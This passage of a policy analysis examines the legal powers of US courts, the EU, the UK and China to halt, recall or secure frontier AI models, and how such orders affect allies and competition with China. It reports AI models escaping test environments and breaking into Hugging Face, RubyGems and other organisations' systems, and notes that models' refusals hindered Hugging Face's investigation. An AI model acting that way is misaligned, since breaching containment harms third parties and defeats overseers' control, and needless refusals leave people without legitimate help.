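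The case shows that a judge may suppress technical information if the danger seems great enough. But the government had a statute covering that kind of information, and it had no comparable statute in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify blocking publication. If a court counted model weights as speech at all, publishing the weights of a model that can break into hardened systems might meet that test, because nobody can recall them afterward. Publishing a paper on a slightly better training method almost certainly would not.

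Mark and Scher think that a law requiring approval before a model's release would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing research, provided that developers had a fair way to challenge a refusal. Congress would have to pass such a law before the president could require approval.

### Hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives anyone of property. Due process usually means notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can sometimes act first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a mine that created an imminent danger to the public. Mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards, and the law gave inspectors a standard to apply.

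The government could likewise issue a stop order for a model on Monday and hold a hearing on Friday, as long as it told the developer what the danger was and how to get the order lifted. Keeping the criteria secret would be a legal problem. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its American wind farms. An AI developer could make a similar argument against an unexplained order.

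The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A temporary halt might not require payment. During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation because the government had not taken the mines for itself. The case is old, and a developer would argue that a long halt is different, but it is a good starting point for the government's defense.

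Taking the weights would be much more expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, and a frontier developer's weights may be its most valuable trade secret. The developer would normally have to sue for payment afterwards and could not block the seizure for lack of payment. Under section 706, however, an owner that rejects the government's figure receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even the remaining quarter could be an enormous sum.

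### How far would judges defer?

Judges generally admit that they know less than the intelligence agencies about foreign threats. They also know that a wrong decision could be catastrophic, as the judge in the *Progressive* case feared. IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September accepted the Pentagon's view of the security risk. If an official testified that a model could disable the power grid, few judges would want to order its immediate release.

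Courts defer much more readily on whether a danger exists than on whether Congress has given the president a particular power. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though the country was fighting the Korean War. The judges who blocked the first TikTok ban did not have to decide whether China was a threat, because IEEPA bars the president from restricting informational materials even when there is one. In 2024 Congress addressed much the same danger with a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025, deferring to the government's security concerns.

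Courts can also act quickly. TikTok sued on 18 September 2020, and a judge blocked the first part of the ban nine days later, on the evening it was due to take effect. To get such a ruling, a developer must show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of interests and the public interest favour it. The last requirement would be the hardest to meet after a Critical finding, because the developer would be asking a judge to risk the release of a model that the developer itself had called dangerous. It might therefore spend several months under the government's order even if it eventually won the case.

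### The suit to halt frontier development

Courts can also order a halt without the president declaring an emergency or a federal agency acting. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, asking for an injunction. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models.

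The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups challenge five practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

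Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly with AI. These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

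As private plaintiffs under this law, the groups would still have to show that they had already lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, and fear of a future catastrophe would not be enough. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time or other resources to respond to the practice it challenges, but preparing a lawsuit does not count.

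They would also have to show that each company's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that it was unlawful, they must identify another law that the company broke. The break-ins might violate anti-hacking laws, but those laws usually require someone to act knowingly, and OpenAI would reply that nobody told its models to attack Hugging Face. Conduct can be unfair without breaking another law, although California courts disagree about the test for unfairness. The companies could argue that the state has already chosen to regulate frontier AI through disclosure, and point out that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have gone further.

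Even if the groups proved all this, a judge might order less than a halt. An injunction has to fit the wrongdoing, so a company that let test agents reach the internet might be ordered to isolate its tests and accept inspections. California judges can also decline to use this law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, as deciding how fast the world's leading AI companies may advance probably would. They might also worry that an order covering five companies would leave other developers free to continue.

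California's attorney general and some local prosecutors could more easily bring a case under the same law, because they don't need to have lost money. They can seek civil penalties as well as an injunction. They would still have to prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, but such a suit may be one of the few existing ways for a government to seek a court order that covers training and internal use.

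## What could the European Union, the United Kingdom and China do?

Suppose an American developer announces a top-tier model, which its staff already use in the United States and which it plans to sell worldwide. The European Union could demand information, test the model and have it kept off the European market, and it could enforce these demands with large fines. It is much less clear that the EU could act while only the developer's American staff use the model. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, so it would depend on the developer's cooperation unless ministers used emergency powers written for disasters. China could keep the model off its own market, but American developers mostly don't sell there.

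### How the EU would hear of the model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those as capable as the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is that capable. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so a new frontier model would almost certainly qualify.

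The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law published on 24 July that took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August. The Commission's online edition of the act includes the amendments.

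Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying, or of learning that it will qualify. Developers plan their computing power well in advance, so the Commission could receive the notice before training ends. If a developer doesn't send one, the Commission can designate the model anyway, and the developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

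Under this duty, the Commission would learn that the model exists, but not that the developer had placed it in its top tier. A model can pass the EU threshold long before its developer considers it dangerous, and the act doesn't require a second notice when the model reaches a tier like OpenAI's Critical.

Developers must also report serious incidents, but they have not always done so. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

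### What the Code of Practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a developer can meet the act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

A signatory must write a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers by what a model can do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. The developer must estimate when it might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has already reached, which gives officials some time to prepare. The developer also sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, generally by the time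 the model goes on sale in Europe.

Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must act before going further. It can keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards as needed and then reassess the risks.

This goes further than anything in American law, because it covers development and use as well as release. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them, so it could clear a top-tier model for release by itself, as OpenAI did with Astra. The AI Office can question that judgement afterwards under the act.

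The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California usually allows 15 days.

### From a question to a recall

Articles 90 to 93 of the act give the Commission several powers over these models. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, Article 90 allows it to send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission may also act without an alert.

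Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a model at the most severe threshold, that could include the capability tests, the reasons for the rating and the security arrangements for the weights. The Commission must state its legal basis and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

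Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance when the documents are not enough. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover a low-refusal version of the model, but the article does not mention one and a developer might dispute this reading.

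The European Commission has the strongest powers, under *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for restriction or withdrawal, so the Commission could in principle ask for the most drastic measure first. But a court would probably expect good evidence before accepting that a recall was necessary.

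The act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

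The Commission can also settle a case without a fine. If a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. The US Commerce Department got similar promises from Anthropic in June, but it had no statutory procedure for making them binding.

None of this is designed to happen quickly. In the two days between Astra's Critical designation and its release, the Commission could have sent questions and perhaps asked for a delay, but it could hardly have finished an evaluation.

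### Has the Commission used these powers?

So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

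In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had broken into the systems of three other organisations. Both developers had earlier supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office did not think these were enough, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, recall or fine under these articles has become public.

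European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks as the "first tool of choice".

Staffing may also limit the EU's AI Office. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Benifei believes the legal powers are sufficient but the office needs more money, expertise and political support to use them.

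### Does the act cover a model that is still inside the company?

The European Commission says the EU's AI Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use. It told Soares that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Several lawyers doubt that the act covers these internal models, because it mostly regulates products and an internal model is not obviously a product.

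The text of the EU AI Act supports both sides on whether developers' obligations apply before a model goes on the market. *Article 2*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Recital 97*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, adds that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market, but it also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations before a model's first release and for safety measures throughout its life. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

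These passages are easier to reconcile if the developer later sells the model in Europe. The Commission could then ask whether the company had assessed the risks properly during development, and fine it if it had not. A developer that plans a European launch therefore has good reason to answer questions early. If it decides not to sell in Europe, the Commission loses most of that leverage, and the developer's American staff can still use the model.

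The act may cover some internal use. It can treat a model as on the market if the developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes the developer's own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission would have a reasonable argument that the act applied if the developer's staff in Dublin used the model for their daily work, but a much weaker one if all the users and servers were in California.

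The break-ins may fall outside the exclusion for research, which does not cover "testing in real world conditions", because OpenAI's models reached real companies' systems. However, the act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI could reply that it had planned a laboratory test that went wrong. The wording therefore leaves room for the strange result that a developer gains protection from the law because its containment failed.

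The Commission's position also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to investigate than the prototype that also broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI put Sol on general sale. Both companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to impose fines began.

Even if the Commission wins these arguments, the act does not expressly let it stop a training run. The Commission might require a developer to change how it trains or tests a model as a risk-reduction measure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem. Pandit also warned that a developer can answer a recall by saying it has shut one model down and is using another.

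### National security stays with the member states

The AI Act does not affect the member states' responsibility for national security, and it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Developers usually sell the same frontier model to businesses, the public and governments. Such a model would remain covered by the Act even if the Pentagon used it, but a separate system built only for the Pentagon would be exempt.

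Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are difficult to tell apart in practice. A model that can break into hospitals and power grids threatens both. The Commission could treat it as a systemic risk under the AI Act, while France or Germany treated it as a matter for their intelligence services under national law. Member states might also hold the best evidence about foreign attackers and have no duty under the act to share it with the AI Office.

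### The United Kingdom tests by agreement

The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had apparently not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra, is part of the government's technology department. It has no statutory powers of its own, so it tests models by agreement with their developers. AISI could not compel an American developer to hand over a model or its test results.

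The broadest British power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations without first passing a law. An emergency includes an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as deaths or the disruption of energy, health services or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning specified activities and requisitioning or confiscating property, with or without compensation.

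On paper, this is broader than any American emergency power, and it could cover training, internal use and the weights. But the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, the need for the regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the emergency. A test result showing that a model could attack the power grid might not meet the first condition, because there may be nobody about to use the model that way. The case would be stronger if criminals had stolen the weights or the model had escaped.

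The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and a court can strike them down. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although ministers can make new ones. The British government appears never to have used this power. During the pandemic, it relied on public-health law and a new statute instead.

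Location is an even greater obstacle. Ministers could stop the model's sale in Britain, but they could not enforce an order against American staff working on American servers. They would have far more control over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals in which someone gains control of a company or an asset, and block those that threaten national security or attach conditions to them. Assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets, and can be abroad if their owner uses them to supply people in Britain. In 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

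Ministers could probably use the same power if the American developer proposed to give a buyer a copy of its weights, at least where the weights were sufficiently connected to the United Kingdom. They might argue that a business customer with API access gains a right to use an asset, but this would stretch a law meant for investment. A developer that trains its own model and uses it internally acquires nothing from anyone, so ministers would have no deal to review.

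Current British cyber law mainly protects the systems that a model might attack. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover operators of essential services, such as energy and water, and some digital businesses, including cloud providers. These organisations must manage security risks and report serious incidents, and regulators can inspect them and fine them up to £17 million. Finding that a model has dangerous capabilities does not count as an incident under these rules, and training such a model does not in itself break them.

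The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the UK's cyber security rules to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also let ministers give regulated companies directions when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Once in force, that power might help protect a British data centre that held the weights of a top-tier model, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the developer should have trained the model.

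The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, but prosecutors must prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If a model broke into a British company's computers without anyone telling it to, prosecutors would struggle to identify a person with that intent and knowledge.

### What Chinese law already requires

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. In practice, this would cover most general chatbots. Regulators can therefore block a launch, which no American agency has clear statutory authority to do.

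However, the assessment was not designed to find top-tier capabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard from April 2025 that covers 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. A model could pass the assessment on all 31 and still be able to break into hardened systems. The 2023 rules also do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a purely internal model would not need to register.

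In this scenario, the American developer would have to register if it wanted to sell to the Chinese public. If it offered the service from abroad without permission, Chinese authorities could have the service blocked. They could not inspect the model in California or stop the developer's staff from using it.

China's general Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It lets governments requisition property for the response and close or restrict premises. Officials wrote it for events such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan added "artificial intelligence security" to the areas that need monitoring and prevention, but the plan does not set a capability threshold at which a developer must stop work.

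An October 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, gives more specific guidance in two non-binding documents. Its September 2025 guidelines for generative AI emergencies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, advise companies to monitor model inputs and outputs, and set out steps for each of four phases. A separate framework, updated the same month, covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

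China's regulators can move quickly without a special AI law. When companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, officials restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. But that order applied to users close to the state, not to a private developer with an unreleased model. The government could probably put heavy informal pressure on a Chinese developer too, but it is hard to judge from published law how it would do so.

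### What Zhang and colleagues propose

Zhang and colleagues want China to make developers adopt safety frameworks like those of the American companies. Before a company could register a model, it would have to publish or file such a framework and test the model for catastrophic risks. The framework would define several capability thresholds above the model's current level and the safeguards the company would add at each. Regulators could use tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The national legislature could instead put the duty into a future AI law.

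None of this is law, but the proposal is fairly practical because it builds on steps that companies already take before a launch. A February 2024 draft of the security standard also mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons. Voluntary promises have had limited results. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Of the summit's 20 signatories from all countries, eight had not published one by then.

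The main weakness is that registration is tied to a public launch, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before any official looked at the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest regular testing, a direct channel to the authorities, and suspending both internal and public access to critically dangerous models. But they present these as measures for companies and regulators to consider, and do not draft a power to order a halt.

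They also cite Anthropic's promise to notify the US government about models that need stronger security. That promise was in an older version of Anthropic's framework but is not in the current one. Its removal supports their argument for binding rules, since a regulator that relied on the promise would no longer be warned.

### The same model under three legal systems

The table assumes that the developer, its staff and its servers are in the United States.

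| Aim | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the finding | The developer must notify the Commission of the model, but not of its tier. The Commission can ask for the rest. | Only if the developer shares it. | Registration applies only if the developer launches in China, and covers other risks. |
| Test the model | Yes, once it is on the EU market. Disputed before then. | By agreement with AISI. | A security assessment before a public launch in China. |
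| Delay the release | Probably, within the EU, through a request backed by fines. | Only through emergency regulations, within the UK. | Yes, within China. |
| Withdraw a released model | Yes, from the EU market. | Only through emergency regulations, within the UK. | Yes, by blocking the service in China. |
| Stop training or internal use | No express power, and the act may not apply. | No practical power over work in the US. | No. |
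| Secure the weights | The Commission can require protection if the act applies. | Ministers may be able to block a transfer with a UK connection. | No. |
| Take control of the model | No. | Only a copy in the UK, in an emergency. | Perhaps a copy in China, in an emergency. |

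## How would intervention affect allies and the competition with China?

If the US government stopped a top-tier model, it would probably lose some of its allies' trust, and it would gain only months before anyone could download a comparable Chinese model. The best test so far is the June export order, which took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. The order alarmed allied politicians, but their governments had already announced their largest spending plans. The benefit to China is harder to judge because Chinese models were already winning customers on price.

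### How allies reacted

By the next day, politicians across Europe were describing the shutdown as a threat to their sovereignty (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call'*, 2026). Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, accused Washington of subjecting AI development to "its logic of power". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but he thought countries would be at fault if they didn't diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

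The order also did some practical harm. In early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and the order blocked that access within days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* still found that trust between European and American cyber experts remained strong because of years of joint operations.

Many politicians called for sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power and data under their own country's control. Two large plans of this kind already existed. The European Commission had released one of them, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. It targets an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. But Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the Commission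 had not confirmed how the package would be funded. The economist Cristina Caffarra called it "very feeble".

Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June that includes a national supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Bloomberg's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) reported the same day that the government also plans to buy stakes in promising Canadian AI companies. The shutdown strengthened both governments' case for plans they had already made.

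Some later decisions may owe more to it. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories" to train AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). On 2 December the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Lab, which will research frontier models with more than €1 billion in initial funding from public and private sources. The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, and one of its aims is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Europe might have done all this anyway, since several of its governments had begun replacing American software well before June.

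These sums won't free Europe from American models soon. A billion euros is small beside the tens of billions of dollars a leading American developer can raise, and the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to figures Nolan cites from the research group Epoch AI. The German Marshall Fund paper treats full technological sovereignty as unachievable and predicts that Europe will move national-security data to its own systems while still using American technology for business. For the next year or two, allies can complain about a shutdown but will have few good substitutes for American models.

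The greater risk to Washington may be in the supply of chips. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of it, and the German Marshall Fund paper argues that no export-control regime for frontier AI will work without them. The United States also leads an alliance called Pax Silica, which aims to build secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. If Washington angers the Dutch over access to a model, they may be less willing to help keep chip-making machines out of China.

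The June order singled out foreigners, and Lutnick gave no public explanation. Allies might take less offence if officials stopped a dangerous model for everyone and shared their evidence with allied testing institutes. They would still lose access, but they would have less reason to suspect that Washington wanted the model for itself.

### What a nationality rule does inside a laboratory

Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. An engineer on a work visa who had helped build Mythos 5 now needed a licence to use it.

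To follow such a rule, a laboratory has to check each employee's status and separate the work accordingly. It may have to restrict access to the model and to any test results or code that reveal how it works. These steps can slow the repairs the government wants, which may be why Lutnick soon exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls.

Under a worldwide rule like the June one, foreign government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), would also need a licence before they could test a model.

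These rules respond to a real security concern. A foreign intelligence service may be able to pressure an employee whose family lives in its country, and one person with access to the weights could do enormous damage. But nationality is a crude test, since a spy agency can also recruit an American citizen. Vetting everyone who can copy the weights would be slower but would address the danger more directly. Eighteen days was too short to show whether foreign researchers would leave American laboratories over such rules, but some probably would if the government imposed them repeatedly.

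### Does stopping an American model send customers to China?

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns in June, but objected mainly to how unpredictably it had acted. If customers and allies can't tell whether they will keep access to an American model, the senators wrote, "they will plan around that uncertainty". Some will turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and no government can switch off.

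The senators sent nine sets of questions and asked for answers within 30 days. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, and how a company could appeal. They also asked whether the administration had assessed the risk that its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI would push customers towards Chinese models.

The senators' evidence for that risk is weak. They pointed out that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, and customers may not have switched. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because American models' refusals hindered the investigation. That is a serious problem, but the developers' safeguards caused it. The senators suspect that developers are making their models too cautious because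 they cannot predict what the government will do, which is possible but hard to prove.

Price may matter more than politics when companies choose Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that companies choose these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese models. Such a customer would switch without any government order. Bresnick agreed with the senators that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse.

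The best Chinese models aren't always cheaper, though. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

Chinese supply is uncertain too. Bresnick saw early signs that officials in Beijing were debating whether to keep foreigners from using China's most advanced models. If they did, foreign customers could keep running the weights they had already downloaded but would get no improvements. American customers might also face restrictions at home. According to Semafor, Republican senator Tom Cotton has urged the administration to ban federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, which he fears may contain hidden backdoors.

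The senators are probably right that repeated, unexplained shutdowns would drive customers away. Their argument is much weaker against a single shutdown with published reasons and a clear way to end it, which is close to what they were asking for.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American models overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this from an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their actual lead could be longer.

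In cybersecurity, where Astra reached Critical, the gap appears wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. In July, AISI put an earlier version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested before. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has grown since the summer.

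Part of the cyber gap may be deliberate, because Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is an encouraging sign that a Chinese developer sees some of the same dangers, but someone with the weights and enough skill might be able to train the ability back in.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, an open-weight model with hacking skills like Astra's would arrive around March or April 2027, six to seven months after OpenAI released Astra. That model might have few safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

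### What would a few months be worth?

The United States' overall lead over China is short, and it could disappear if the government stopped all frontier training in the country for three months while Chinese developers carried on. Stopping a release would sacrifice much less of that lead. The June order cut off customers but did not forbid Anthropic to train its next model, so the company could keep making technical progress. Delaying a release might even slow rivals down, because some of them train their models on the answers of American ones.

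A short lead also affects how much a developer loses if its model weights are stolen. A rival only three months behind has the staff and computing power to use stolen weights immediately, and could move ahead by combining them with its own advances. But the theft would save it only three months, far less than it would save a rival three years behind. Theft therefore matters most in areas where the gap is larger, such as hacking, or where the developer has a much better model that it has not released. An order that halted the developer's work but left the weights poorly guarded would be the worst outcome, because a thief could catch up during the halt.

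Even if a comparable model will soon be available to download, a stop order can give a government time to prepare, but it would gain very little by only waiting. If officials kept a model like Astra from the public for six months but let defenders use it, the defenders could find and repair many of the flaws that the later open model would exploit. They would have to get the repairs to users quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

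The delay helps less against biological threats, because vaccines and new screening systems usually take longer to develop than a software update. It helps more against dangers inside the company, because stopping a developer's model that is likely to break out of its test environment prevents that accident regardless of what a Chinese laboratory later releases.

### Would rivals see a government project as a weapons programme?

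The US government could try to take over frontier development and run it as a government project instead of ordering a developer to stop. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, so a rival government could reasonably take the comparison as a threat.

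*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines such a project without recommending one. The project's goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and its leaders would need a plan for responding to sabotage and threats of military action as they got closer. A rival would struggle to tell whether the project was defensive, because a model that finds flaws in power-grid software can help to repair the grid or to attack it. The rival would also have less information than it does now, because a classified project would probably publish almost nothing, whereas OpenAI published long test results for Astra. If the lead were only a few months, each side might feel it had no time to find out what the other intended.

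The first argument for state control is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a policy research organisation, that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. A government project could also require staff to report dangerous abilities immediately and give a board the legal power to stop work. State control might make diplomacy easier too, because China can't sign a treaty with OpenAI, and an American promise to pause would be more credible if the US government controlled the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project include a team to develop ways to check that both sides keep such a promise.

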